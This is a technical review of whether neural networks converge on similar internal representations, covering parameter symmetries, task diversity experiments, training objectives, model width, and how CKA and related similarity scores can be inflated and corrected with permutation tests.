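Suppose a network has two linear layers with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. Its hidden layer holds $h=W_1x$ and its output is $W_2h$. For any invertible matrix *G*,

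$$W_2W_1x=(W_2G^{-1})(GW_1)x$$

As Kornblith and colleagues noted, the output does not change, but the hidden layer now holds $Gh$ instead of $h$. The kernel entry for inputs *i* and *j* changes from $h_i^\top h_j$ to $h_i^\top G^\top G\,h_j$, so the kernel matrix changes unless *G* only rotates or reflects.

The change can be large. Take a hidden layer with 100 uncorrelated features of equal variance, and let *G* stretch one of them tenfold. That feature now accounts for half of the total variance, and linear CKA between the two versions is

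$$\frac{10^2+99}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{10^4+99}}\approx 0.20$$

A threefold stretch would leave CKA at about 0.80, and a hundredfold stretch would lower it to 0.10. Putting a ReLU between the layers rules out most choices of *G* but still allows this kind of stretch, because multiplying a unit's input by ten also multiplies its output by ten.

In *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025), Braun, Grant and Saxe worked out every solution that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible training loss, and grouped them by what else, if anything, each one minimises.

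| Type of solution | What it minimises besides the loss | Kernel of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | size of the overall map $W_2W_1$ | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | size of the hidden activations plus size of $W_2$ | unique, given the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | size of $W_1$ plus size of $W_2$ | unique, given the training data |

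In one solution, the hidden representations of the training items, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant, chosen to show how much freedom the first two types have. The network still solved its task perfectly.

Each of the last two types has its own unique kernel. In a task where the network learned the positions of items in a hierarchy, the minimum-representation-norm kernel reflected only the hierarchy, while the minimum-weight-norm kernel also reflected the statistics of the inputs. The two kernels are the same if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. So even two norm-minimising networks can compute the same function with different kernels if they minimise different norms.

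Networks can also have the same hidden representation but compute different functions, since changing only $W_2$ changes the function and not the hidden representation. Braun and colleagues moved networks randomly through the set of solutions and found that how well one network's hidden layer linearly predicted another's depended mainly on the types of solution, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function.

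They then asked what could push a network towards a unique kernel. Robustness to noise in the *weights* does. If the network in the 100-feature example has to copy its inputs, the squared weights add up to 200 in the plain version and about 298 in the stretched version, so small random changes to all the weights cause about 49% more error in the stretched version. In general, the solutions that best withstand such noise are the ones with minimum representation norm. Good performance on new data does not push a network towards a unique kernel, and neither does robustness to noisy inputs, because input noise passes through both layers and its effect depends only on the product $W_2W_1$.

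Braun and colleagues showed something similar in a nonlinear network. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, then changed its hidden activations for 1,024 of the images so that the activations formed a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same digit as before for each image in the training set.

### Spare units make room for more kernels

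Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extended the analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. A kernel is a sum with one term for each hidden unit, so anything that adds or reweights units without affecting the output changes the kernel. They studied a broad class of such changes and proved that each one combines three operations or their inverses:

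- **Addition.** A new unit with zero outgoing weight, or a group of units whose contributions cancel, adds terms to the kernel and nothing to the output.
- **Duplication.** Replacing a unit with five copies, each with a fifth of the outgoing weight, multiplies its term by five.
- **Scaling.** Tripling a ReLU unit's activation and dividing its outgoing weights by three multiplies its term by nine.

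The kernel therefore has an essential part, which comes from features the function needs, and an auxiliary part, which comes from everything else. With enough spare units, the auxiliary part can outweigh the essential one. For example, a network can contain the features of another network that computes something entirely different, without those features affecting its output. If they are scaled up enough, the two networks' kernels become almost perfectly correlated.

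For ReLU and similar units, the range of possible similarity scores grows with every added unit until it reaches a limit that does not depend on the function. If no input is a weighted average of the others (allowing negative weights), as is usual for a modest number of photographs, the limit is the full range of correlations from −1 to 1. But for *P* inputs, the full range is guaranteed only once the layer has $P(P-1)/2-1$ more units than the function requires. For the 1,024 inputs common in this literature, that is 523,775 spare units, while a layer of a standard vision transformer has 3,072 hidden units. Smaller layers also allow some variation in scores, but the theorem does not determine how much.

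Theiss and colleagues question the task-generality hypothesis, arguing that a harder task may leave fewer workable functions without leaving fewer ways to implement them, particularly if engineers use a larger model for the harder task. Contravariance therefore can't explain shared representations by itself. Yamins and Nayebi avoid the problem by assuming minimal networks, which have no task-irrelevant units to alter the core geometry.

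Theiss and colleagues also found that ordinary training can produce different internals. They repeatedly trained ReLU networks with two hidden units on XOR, the task of telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Gradient descent reached six distinct solutions in two families, and kernels from different families were nearly uncorrelated. The families compute different functions, which agree on the four possible inputs but differ at points between them. Choosing the smallest weights gives each function a single kernel at any width, but it does not determine which function the network computes.

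### Training does not pick solutions at random

Defenders of convergence can accept all of this algebra. It shows which solutions exist, but a trained network's internals depend on which of those solutions training reaches.

Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, tested this on a task built around the opening example. A two-layer linear network learns to copy its input from noisy examples, so for any invertible *A*, the first layer can apply *A* and the second can undo it. All these solutions have the same expected loss, but SGD consistently settled on particular ones.

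The noise penalty from Ziyin and Chuang's theorem explains why. In one dimension, the first layer multiplies by *w* and the second by 1/*w*, and the penalty is proportional to

$$w^2+\frac{1}{w^2}$$

which is 2 when *w* is 1 or −1 and about 100 when *w* is 10. Training first found a solution and then drifted along the curve of equally good ones to 1 or −1. With 16 dimensions and equal noise in every direction, the first layer came close to a pure rotation or reflection in all 16 runs, which leaves the kernel as it was.

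Unequal noise stretches the hidden layer only weakly, because the stretch scales with the fourth root of the noise variance. For training to produce a tenfold stretch this way, the noise in one direction would need 10,000 times the variance of the noise in another. Two networks trained on the same data would also have the same noise, and so the same stretch.

Training picks out one representation for each architecture, but that representation can differ between architectures. When Arditi and colleagues wrote each weight matrix as a product of two, which does not change the functions the network can compute, the stretch disappeared. If the noise in one of two directions has 16 times the variance of the noise in the other, the plain network stretches one axis twice as much as the other, while the rewritten network does not. CKA between the two networks is then about 0.86. The analysis is also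 limited to linear networks, and it predicts where SGD will settle without proving that it must settle there.

A second defence is that many of the differences are irrelevant. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that two models can solve the same task while discarding different information that the task doesn't need. It treats representational similarity as the limiting case in which the task is to reconstruct the whole input. On this view, models that differ on a coarse task should differ less on a finer one, because it leaves less information to discard. Stretching a representation is also irrelevant if a linear map can undo it, because later layers could still reconstruct the same information.

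This defence works for stitching but less well for kernels. The tenfold stretch doesn't matter if the claim is only that models carry the same usable information. But anyone who cites a high CKA score as evidence of convergence can't dismiss a low one as irrelevant.

### Does training order leave a trace?

If training always led to the same representation, a network's early training should stop affecting its representation once later training is the same. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested this with 20 pairs of small image networks, each pair starting from identical weights. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, using the same batches in the same order.

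Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks were at least 97% accurate and within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Sixteen of the 20 pairs met this criterion within 10,000 training steps. Their representational difference, measured as 1 minus the average CKA at two layers, averaged 0.139 at the point of matching.

More training did not remove the difference. In a separate run of five pairs, it was 0.153 after 10,000 steps and 0.190 after 50,000. The difference was also present (0.162) when the first two stages used upright and rotated versions of all ten digits, so it does not depend on learning the digits in separate groups. Replacing ReLU with a variant that never fully switches off lowered the difference at 50,000 steps from 0.155 to 0.115, though five pairs are too few to be sure of that effect.

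The two representations still held much the same information. New linear classifiers trained on each performed within half a percentage point of each other when they had 500 labelled examples of each digit. With 50 examples of each, the representation from one training order did about 0.6 points better. The geometry therefore slightly affected how quickly a new classifier could learn.

Three things limit what follows from this:

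- The experiment used one small architecture on MNIST, which is among the easiest tasks in machine learning. The task-generality and capacity hypotheses both expect the least convergence there.
- There is no comparison with ordinary variation between seeds. If two networks with the same training order but different seeds also differed by 0.14, the order would not have added anything unusual.
- The matched networks did not compute the same function. They gave different answers for about 3% of pictures, although after 10,000 steps each was wrong on only about 1.5%, which suggests that they made mostly different mistakes.

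Mutlu's experiment is therefore good evidence that history can persist in a small network but weak evidence about how much it matters in a large one.

### Language models that agree most when they fail

According to the Anna Karenina argument, models should be most alike where they succeed. *Convergence Without Understanding* tested this problem by problem, using 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. For a core group of 14 models, the average CKA was 0.897 on questions that at most four models answered correctly, and 0.830 on questions that at least ten did. Neighbour agreement also fell, from 0.645 to 0.584. Adding two models of about 70 billion parameters barely changed the gap.

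Pairs of models had more similar representations on questions where they gave different answers (CKA of 0.951) than on questions where they gave the same answer (0.906), so agreement on answers did not explain the similarity. The paper's explanation is that models spread their attention more evenly over the words on hard questions, which makes each representation a less distinctive average of the input. The evidence for this is a moderate correlation in six models.

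The four subjects did not behave alike:

| Subject | CKA on hard questions minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| Science | +0.110 |
| Popular misconceptions | +0.084 |
| Common sense | +0.007 |
| Mathematics | −0.122 |

In mathematics, models were more alike on the problems they solved, as the Anna Karenina argument predicts. The paper suggests that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must use similar ones. This explanation is close to the contravariance principle, but it is post hoc and still needs testing.

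The models' representations were also more similar in earlier layers than in later ones. The paper divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Language models thus seem to differ more in how they produce answers than in how they encode questions.

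These results count against the claim that success *on a particular input* makes representations alike. They are weaker evidence about overall competence, because the hard and easy questions are different texts, and any transformer may represent some sets of texts as more alike. The untrained baseline would help to settle this if it separated hard questions from easy ones, but it pools all 800. The results also don't address whether larger models are more alike than smaller ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, accept the findings but still see similarity rising with scale among models of the same kind.

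### The same picture drawn in two ways

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives the coordinates of one pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture. The activations of any hidden unit across all pixels also form a picture, so the whole computation can be viewed as images.

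The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing which ones should have offspring, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that generated them. Kumar and colleagues gave the second network the same architecture but new random weights. They then trained it with SGD to copy the first network's picture of a skull, and the two pictures look identical.

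In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. Changing one weight might widen the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the hidden units form an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a weight distorts the picture in ways that make no visual sense.

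Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network handles the two halves of the skull separately when one mechanism would do, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. They suspect that large models have the same defect. One of their examples is GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, which could mean either that it had learned a single method of adding or that its separate methods covered more cases.

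The skull example clearly shows that two networks can compute the same function everywhere with different internals. It is much weaker evidence against convergence between *trained* networks, because only one of the two was trained with SGD. Two SGD networks might be fractured in similar ways. Each network also learned only one picture, which is far from a broad range of tasks. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on many skulls might lead a network to discover symmetry, as the task-generality hypothesis would predict, or might only produce more fractures, but they left that experiment to others. They also caution that other uses of SGD may avoid the problem. They tried a different choice of axes for the hidden layer, and the disorder remained.

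Later papers have mostly built on the hypothesis or qualified it. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's sparse wiring, reset the other weights and retrained it with gradient descent, which produced partly symmetric hidden features. They got a similar result by repeatedly removing duplicate units from a dense network, which reduced it from 5,477 weights to 343. Other pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not produce this result, and each picture had a best network depth. Training never recovered the full organisation of the evolved networks. On this evidence, fracturing depends heavily on architecture, and removing redundancy reduces it, which fits the importance of minimality in the convergence theorems.

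*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) interprets the skull as another case of the freedom in the opening algebra. Two representations can be equivalent for every ordinary output and still respond differently when someone intervenes on them, so their differences may matter. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) pursues a practical consequence, that a well-organised network should lose less of an old skill while learning a related new one. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) adds a term to the training loss that rewards regular patterns like those in the Picbreeder networks. This term would be unnecessary if ordinary training reliably found the best representation.

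### Other reasons for networks to be alike

The sceptics must also explain why so many networks *are* similar. They can do so without any of the three hypotheses.

Shared architecture is the best documented alternative explanation for similar representations. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, untrained language models were more alike than trained ones. Its 14 core models are all transformers, and ten of the 91 pairs come from the same family, such as Qwen or Gemma. Huh and colleagues' 78 vision models came from only two families of design. Wider layers also score higher on some similarity measures by chance, which can add to the effect.

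Shared data could produce similarity that has little to do with the structure of the world. Two language models trained on the same web pages learn the same facts, clichés and errors, and have the same gaps in their knowledge. *Convergence Without Understanding* cites work by Li and colleagues (2025) as evidence that overlap in datasets and tasks causes similarity. Training two networks on separate sets of pictures, as Bansal and colleagues did, removes the overlap in individual examples, but the sets still have things in common if the same people collected and labelled them in the same way.

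Researchers' habits are harder to measure. Laboratories copy one another's optimizers, data filters and training schedules, and they abandon designs that do poorly on the usual benchmarks. The models available for comparison have therefore passed through a common selection process. A very different design might perform just as well after a decade of similar effort, but researchers can't include it in a comparison until someone builds it.

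Shared data and training recipes can also explain why more capable models are more similar. The strongest models tend to train on the largest share of the public web, so their data overlap more, and laboratories copy the most effective recipes first.

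## Whether training on more tasks makes representations more alike

Several teams have trained small networks from scratch and chosen which tasks each one learned, to separate the effect of the number of tasks from the effects of shared data and training recipes.

### Seven tasks on one map

The most direct test is in Core Francisco Park's *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*. Park placed 5,075 real cities on a flat map and gave each a random number as its name. Small transformers then learned to complete lines such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", where 769 is the distance between the two cities. The training data contained no coordinates, so the networks could learn a city's location only from the answers to questions about it.

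There were seven kinds of question. When a network trained on only one of them, its representations of the cities took a shape that depended on the task:

| Task | Question | Shape after training on this task alone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | threads |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | arcs |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | a two-dimensional surface |
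| Compass | In which of eight directions does one city lie from another? | separate clusters |
| Inside | Does a city lie within the outline of several others? | a diffuse cloud |
| Perimeter | How long is the boundary through several cities? | a two-dimensional surface |
| Crossing | Do the lines between two pairs of cities cross? | none, because training failed |

In the fifth of the six layers, CKA between networks trained on different single tasks fell as low as 0.48. Even networks trained on the same task from different seeds could differ substantially.

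Park then trained networks on two or three tasks at once. Even among networks with no task in common, such as one trained on distance and angle and another on compass and perimeter, average CKA rose sharply from one task to two. It levelled off near 0.85 in layers 4 to 6 but was still rising at three tasks in layer 3. Networks trained on the same two tasks with different seeds also became more alike, with a CKA of at least 0.89.

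Better performance does not explain the rise in similarity. The single-task networks were also accurate, except those trained on crossing, which Park left out of the averages. Their representations settled within about the first 15% of training, so Park had not stopped training too early. These results are much better evidence for the task-generality hypothesis than a correlation across finished models.

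CKA doesn't show how the extra tasks changed the representations. A shorter version of the study, *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, reports that all the models represented the map in a linear form, and that training on several tasks made this part of the representation larger until it dominated. CKA gives the most weight to high-variance directions, so this growth alone could raise the score. Suppose two networks share two directions (the map coordinates), and each also has eight private directions unrelated to the other's. If all ten directions have equal variance, linear CKA is 0.2. If both networks double their activations along the two shared directions, it rises to 0.8, although neither network has gained or lost any information. Some of the convergence Park measured may therefore be growth in directions the networks already shared. Such stretching doesn't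 affect linear stitching, which might have shown that the single-task networks were already fairly compatible, but Park did not test it.

### What else changed with the number of tasks

Each network trained on 42 million lines in total, but Park generated only one million distinct lines per task. A one-task network therefore trained on each line 42 times, while a three-task network trained on each of its three million distinct lines 14 times. Park argues that task diversity, and not just the quantity of data, drives the convergence, but adding tasks also increased the number of distinct lines. Separating the two effects would require training a one-task network on three million distinct lines.

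No network trained only on the crossing task learned it, but every network trained on crossing and any one other task did. Park speculates that the other task gives the network a map that it can use for crossing. The task-generality hypothesis is about how many solutions exist, but a solution to crossing existed all along, since the network trained on all seven tasks found one. The second task made a solution easier to reach. Extra tasks can therefore affect similarity by changing which solutions training reaches, even if they rule out very few.

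All the networks were small transformers of one design, and most of the comparisons rest on three seeds. The tasks were also unusually favourable to convergence, because they all depend on the same two coordinates. In the linear example of task constraints, networks with entirely different tasks still had to overlap when all the tasks drew on a few common directions. Park's city experiment is a trained version of that case. It shows that networks can find the common facts without being given them, but not that the tasks in ordinary training data share such a compact set of facts.

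### When a shared map fails to update

Convergence during training also did not guarantee that a network would use its map when it learned something new. Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called them Atlantis, and taught them to the seven-task network by fine-tuning it on one task at a time. If the network used one map for everything, learning the cities' locations through any task should have helped with every other task. Learning them through angles did help with every task, but learning them through distances helped only with distances.

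Park expected fine-tuning on two tasks together to work as well as fine-tuning on the better of the two alone, but pairs that included distance did worse. After fine-tuning on those pairs, a linear readout fitted to the original cities misplaced Atlantis by nearly ten times as much as after fine-tuning on pairs without distance. A network that learned Atlantis from the start placed it as accurately as any other city, so its location did not cause the error.

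Distance was also the task whose single-task networks had been least like those trained on other tasks. Park calls such tasks divergent. The finding is a correlation, though a network with about four times as many parameters showed the same disruption. It means two networks with a CKA of 0.85 may still respond quite differently to further training, so they may not stay alike.

### Integers and permutations

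*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to sets of up to 16 tasks. One of its two task collections concerns integers and includes addition, greatest common divisors and reversing a number's digits. The other concerns permutations, which are orderings of the numbers from 1 to *n*. Each of its 32 tasks is to compute one property of an ordering, such as how many numbers are in their original place.

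They first measured how well a linear readout could recover properties that a network had never been trained on. The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in a property that the readout explains.

| Tasks in training | Integers, transformer | Permutations, transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.207 |
| 8 | – | 0.308 |
| 16 | 0.371 | 0.301 |

For permutations, an untrained transformer scored 0.215, so training on one task did not help with the others. Simple feed-forward networks trained on the integer tasks showed no upward trend, so the benefit of extra tasks seems to depend on the architecture. Meng and colleagues suggest that transformers may more easily build representations that suit several tasks, but the feed-forward networks also had only one block of layers, while the transformers had four.

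Richer representations are not necessarily more alike. Meng and colleagues do not report CKA for each number of tasks, but two of their permutation experiments allow a rough comparison. Networks trained on one task each, with no direct relation between the tasks, had an average CKA of 0.09. Networks trained on four tasks each, with no tasks in common and no direct relations between the two sets, averaged 0.29. This increase is in the same direction as Park's result, though the CKA values are far lower. The evidence is weak because the experiments were separate and there is no CKA baseline for untrained networks.

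Here too, the effect of adding tasks is harder to isolate because every network trained for 20,000 steps, however many tasks it had. A network with 16 tasks was therefore trained on each one a sixteenth as often as a network with a single task. Accuracy on some tasks fell sharply as a result, with the transformer's accuracy on addition dropping from 86% with eight tasks to 35% with 16. These networks are not a fair test of what 16 tasks require, because they hadn't learned all 16 well. Park's networks were also trained on each task less often as tasks were added, but they still learned their tasks well.

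### Related tasks and shared facts

If similarity comes from what tasks have in common, networks trained on related tasks should be more alike. Meng and colleagues tested this with eight pairs of permutation properties that have an exact mathematical relation. A *descent* is a place where a number is followed by a smaller one, so the ordering 3, 1, 4, 2 has two descents. Its inverse lists the positions of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives 2, 4, 1, 3 and has one descent. Descents in the inverse are called *recoils* of the original ordering, so 3, 1, 4, 2 has one recoil.

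Among networks trained on a single property, related pairs had an average CKA of 0.14 and other pairs 0.09. The difference is small but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.015). When one network received a permutation and its partner received the matching transformed version (the inverse, for descents and recoils), CKA rose for all eight relations. CKA was lower with a different transformation, so the networks had evidently learned something about the mathematics of their task.

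In networks with four tasks each, relatedness had no consistent effect:

| Related pairs between the two task sets | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.36 |

CKA rose steadily in only one of the 12 combinations of task sets and seeds. It was higher with four related pairs than with none in seven combinations and lower in five, a split one would expect by chance.

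This result is compatible with Park's, and with the idea that common structure makes networks alike, if the structure that matters is shared facts rather than shared operations. Descents and recoils involve the same operation on different inputs. For any one permutation they are usually different numbers, and a network can compute one without representing the other. Park's tasks are different operations on the same facts, since the distance and the compass direction between two cities both follow from where the cities are. CKA compares representations of the same input, so it should respond much more to shared facts than to shared operations.

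Relatedness mattered much more for learning a new task. Meng and colleagues gave trained transformers twenty examples of subtracting one from a number. A network trained on eight tasks, including adding one, reached 72% accuracy. When its training left out adding one, it reached only 17%. A network trained on all sixteen tasks did worse than the network trained on eight, even with twice the training.

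*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) suggests that adding tasks helps until the tasks cover all the independent factors that describe the input. When the tasks together covered all the factors, recurrent networks, which process an input one step at a time, learned to represent the factors in a form that a linear readout could use, even in new situations. Transformers did the same once there were at least as many tasks as factors.

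Park's CKA levelled off at two tasks, which matches the number of factors for a city on a flat map. This may be a coincidence, because each of Park's tasks already depends on both coordinates. But if the number of tasks needed depends on the number of factors, that would also explain why the permutation networks remained so different, since two or four numbers can't describe an ordering of up to 30 items. The link still needs a direct test, because the experiment on factors measured how readable they were within one network, not how similar two networks were.

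### The objective can matter more than the number of tasks

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, found that language models resemble vision models less than text networks with a narrower objective do. If the number of tasks were the main cause of convergence, language models should resemble them more, because Huh and colleagues count next-word prediction as training on a great many tasks.

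They used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns to give matching inputs similar vectors while a second term in the loss keeps the vectors spread out. What the network learns depends on what counts as a match. In one version, a match was two descriptions of the same picture. In another, it was two fragments of the same description. A third network had the same size and the same texts but learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The texts described 2.16 million web pictures, and none of the text networks saw the pictures themselves. The team then compared each network with DINOv2, a vision model, using the mutual nearest-neighbour score on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs from the original work:

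| Training objective for the text network | Score with DINOv2 |
|---|---|
| Match two descriptions of one picture | 0.108 |
| Predict the next token | 0.071 |
| Match two fragments of one description | 0.053 |

On a larger collection, next-token prediction needed about 42 times as many samples to reach the score that matching descriptions had reached. Pairing descriptions by picture could give the network extra information about the pictures, so the team also trained a next-token network on pairs of captions of the same picture. This test used a smaller set of captions and a different vision network for comparison. The pairs raised the next-token network's score only from 0.042 to 0.043, while matching the captions gave 0.062. Most of the benefit therefore came from training the network to match the pairs, rather than from the extra information in them.

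Balestriero and LeCun also prove why this should work in an idealised case. Suppose a picture and a caption each fully determine the scene they show, and the vision and text networks treat the same pairs of scenes as matches. The two training problems are then mathematically equivalent, so they have the same best solutions. If the best solution is unique up to rotation, the two networks must agree up to rotation. The theorem does not involve the number of tasks. Real captions leave out most of a scene, which breaks the theorem's first assumption. Even the team's best text network scored only 0.184 with DINOv2 on the Wikipedia pairs.

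A further test with video supports the idea that networks with similar training objectives learn similar representations. One image network learned to match different frames of a clip, and another learned to match crops of a single frame. DINOv2, which also learned from crops, was more similar to the crop-matching network (0.144) than to the frame-matching one (0.132), even though matching frames had made the image networks more similar to text networks.

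Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied networks that predict what a simulated scene will look like after an action. The predictors all had the same kind of objective, but each received its input from a different frozen vision model. Over ten passes through the data, predictors built on two transformer-based vision models, SigLIP and MAE, generally became more like a reference predictor built on DINOv2, while one built on a ResNet did not. Li and colleagues conclude that architecture limits how much a shared objective can make representations alike. But the ResNet-based system was also much worse at planning, with a success rate of 26% against 90% on a task that involved pushing an object, so its predictor could equally have failed to become more like the reference because it learned poorly.

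### Evidence from larger collections of models

Surveys of finished models cover far more variety than the small experiments, but they have confounds that those experiments avoid. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) computed CKA between 64 vision models on 23 sets of images to test whether pairs of models that were relatively alike on one set were also relatively alike on another. The average correlation was 0.76. The correlation was highest among models trained without labels, and the training objective affected it more than architecture or size did. Models trained on pictures with captions were the most alike overall, but they were also the only ones trained on the largest datasets, so the survey can't fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

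Ciernik and colleagues also found many pairs of models that were accurate on ImageNet but had quite different representations. Cao and Yamins had used ImageNet's task, sorting photographs into a thousand classes, as their example of one hard enough to leave few solutions. On narrower datasets, such as pictures of flowers, accurate models tended to have similar representations. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied pictures offer more kinds of clues, and so more ways to classify them correctly. If so, broadening a task can add workable strategies as well as constraints.

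In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) took the similarities that each of 162 vision models assigned to 22,248 photographs and broke them down into 50 components per model. They then measured how consistently each component reappeared in the other models. Objective, architecture, training data, size and performance did not explain which components were widely shared. People could usually say what the widely shared components represented, most often a kind of object such as animals or food, but they could not make sense of 78% of the least shared components. These results need not contradict Ciernik and colleagues, because an objective may affect how similar two models are overall without determining which components most models have.

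The representations that language models share appear to depend on the task. In *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace*, Kim and Lee (2026) took 50 models and three sets of exam-style questions, and found the directions in each model's representation that best separated right answers from wrong ones. For the same set of questions, these directions matched closely across models, with a similarity of up to 0.87, compared with about 0.001 for random directions. For different sets, they were nearly at right angles unless the questions called for similar skills. We should expect some agreement when the questions and correct answers are the same, and random directions don't control for that. Even so, the result fits the version of the linear example in which each task fixes its own directions. In that version, two models trained on the same broad range of tasks would share many directions, while models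 trained on equally broad but different ranges might share few.

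## Whether model size itself makes representations more alike

The capacity hypothesis predicts that two large networks will be more alike than two small ones, even when all four train on the same tasks and data. The simplest test is to train one kind of network at several widths (numbers of units per layer), using several random seeds for each width, and check whether the wide networks resemble one another more than the narrow ones do.

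### Wider networks from different seeds

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 at 13 widths, from a quarter of the standard width to seven times it, with five seeds at each. They compared the networks using canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds pairs of directions, one in each representation, whose activations are correlated. CCA ignores every invertible linear map, so it treats more representations as equivalent than CKA does. The wide networks' representations were much more similar to each other than the narrow networks' were.

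Morcos and colleagues compared 128 randomly chosen filters (the units of a convolutional layer) from the last layer of each network. The narrowest networks had only 128 filters there and the widest had 28 times as many, so sampling could only make the wide networks look less alike, not more. But the wider networks also classified new pictures more accurately, and the correlation between test accuracy and CCA distance was −0.96, so we can't tell from this experiment whether width or better performance made the networks alike.

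Kornblith and colleagues repeated the comparison with CKA, using ten CIFAR-10 networks. CKA between networks approached 1 as width grew, and it did so at smaller widths in the early layers than in the later ones. Networks were generally more similar to others of the same width than to the widest network.

A result from Vyas and colleagues suggests why. They trained networks of different widths on data in which no example repeats. Early in training, wide networks had the same loss and made the same predictions on individual test inputs. On CIFAR-5m, a set of millions of computer-generated pictures, this lasted until the end of training, and the networks' internal representations were consistent too. On ImageNet and language modelling, differences between widths grew as training went on, for two reasons:

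- **Variance.** A network's outputs depend on its seed, and this variation shrinks in proportion to width, as the theory of very wide networks predicts. Averaging the outputs of several networks removes it.
- **Bias.** Even after averaging, a group of narrow networks performed worse than one wide network. Narrow networks therefore differ from wide ones in a way that has nothing to do with the seed.

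Suppose that, on a typical input, the average narrow network's output differs from the average wide network's by *b*, and that the variance between seeds is $V_n$ for narrow networks and $V_w$ for wide ones. The expected squared differences in output are then

$$\text{narrow–narrow: } 2V_n \qquad \text{narrow–wide: } b^2+V_n+V_w \qquad \text{wide–wide: } 2V_w$$

With made-up values of *b* = 0.3, $V_n$ = 0.04 and $V_w$ = 0.004, the difference is 0.08 between two narrow networks, 0.134 between a narrow and a wide one, and 0.008 between two wide ones. Two wide networks are the most alike, but two narrow ones are still more alike than a narrow and a wide one. Kornblith and colleagues found the same pattern in representations. Because of their common bias, small networks of one architecture learn partly the same substitute for the best solution, whereas the capacity hypothesis assumes that each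 learns its own.

Extra capacity can also create differences. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found that when a network is large relative to its training set, a block of its layers develops representations that are nearly identical to one another. These layers pass along one dominant direction of variation, and the block's representations differ from model to model. Outside the block, representations were often similar across widths and depths. So whether larger networks are more alike may depend on how much data they are trained on. They also found that wide and deep networks with similar overall accuracy tended to make mistakes on different classes, which suggests that adding units and adding layers have different effects.

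### How size inflates a similarity score

Many later studies compared trained models of very different sizes on about a thousand inputs. Gröger and colleagues showed that in this setting, greater width or depth can raise a similarity score even when the models are no more alike.

To see the effect of width, suppose two unrelated models each represent every input as a list of *d* random numbers. When *d* is large, random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. Each kernel then has large entries on the diagonal, where an input meets itself, and entries near zero everywhere else, so the two kernels look almost identical. For *n* inputs, the expected linear CKA is roughly

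$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated random representations have a CKA score of about 0.11 at a width of 128, 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.89 at 8,192. Width also inflates the scores of models whose representations are related. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a simple pair of partly related random representations, CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever their true similarity.

Trained networks concentrate their variation in fewer directions than they have units, which lowers the chance level. Shi and colleagues give it exactly. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the *i*-th principal direction of a representation, its effective dimension is

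$$p=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

and the average CKA between models A and B after randomly re-pairing their inputs is $\sqrt{p_A\,p_B}/(n-1)$. The early results on width are fairly safe from this problem. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, so a chance score of even 0.5 would require an effective dimension of about 5,000. In the last hidden layer, Kornblith and colleagues found that the structure two networks shared had only about ten dimensions.

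Depth can raise similarity scores because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model give 288 comparisons, and two 48-layer models give 2,304. The highest of many chance scores is usually higher than the highest of a few. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so the effects of depth and width add up.

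### The permutation test

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how high the same two models would score if their inputs did not correspond:

1. Compute the score in the usual way. If the study reports the highest score over all pairs of layers, take that.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each picture is paired with a random caption. Use the same shuffle for all layers. The models keep their width, depth and geometry, and only the correspondence between them is lost.
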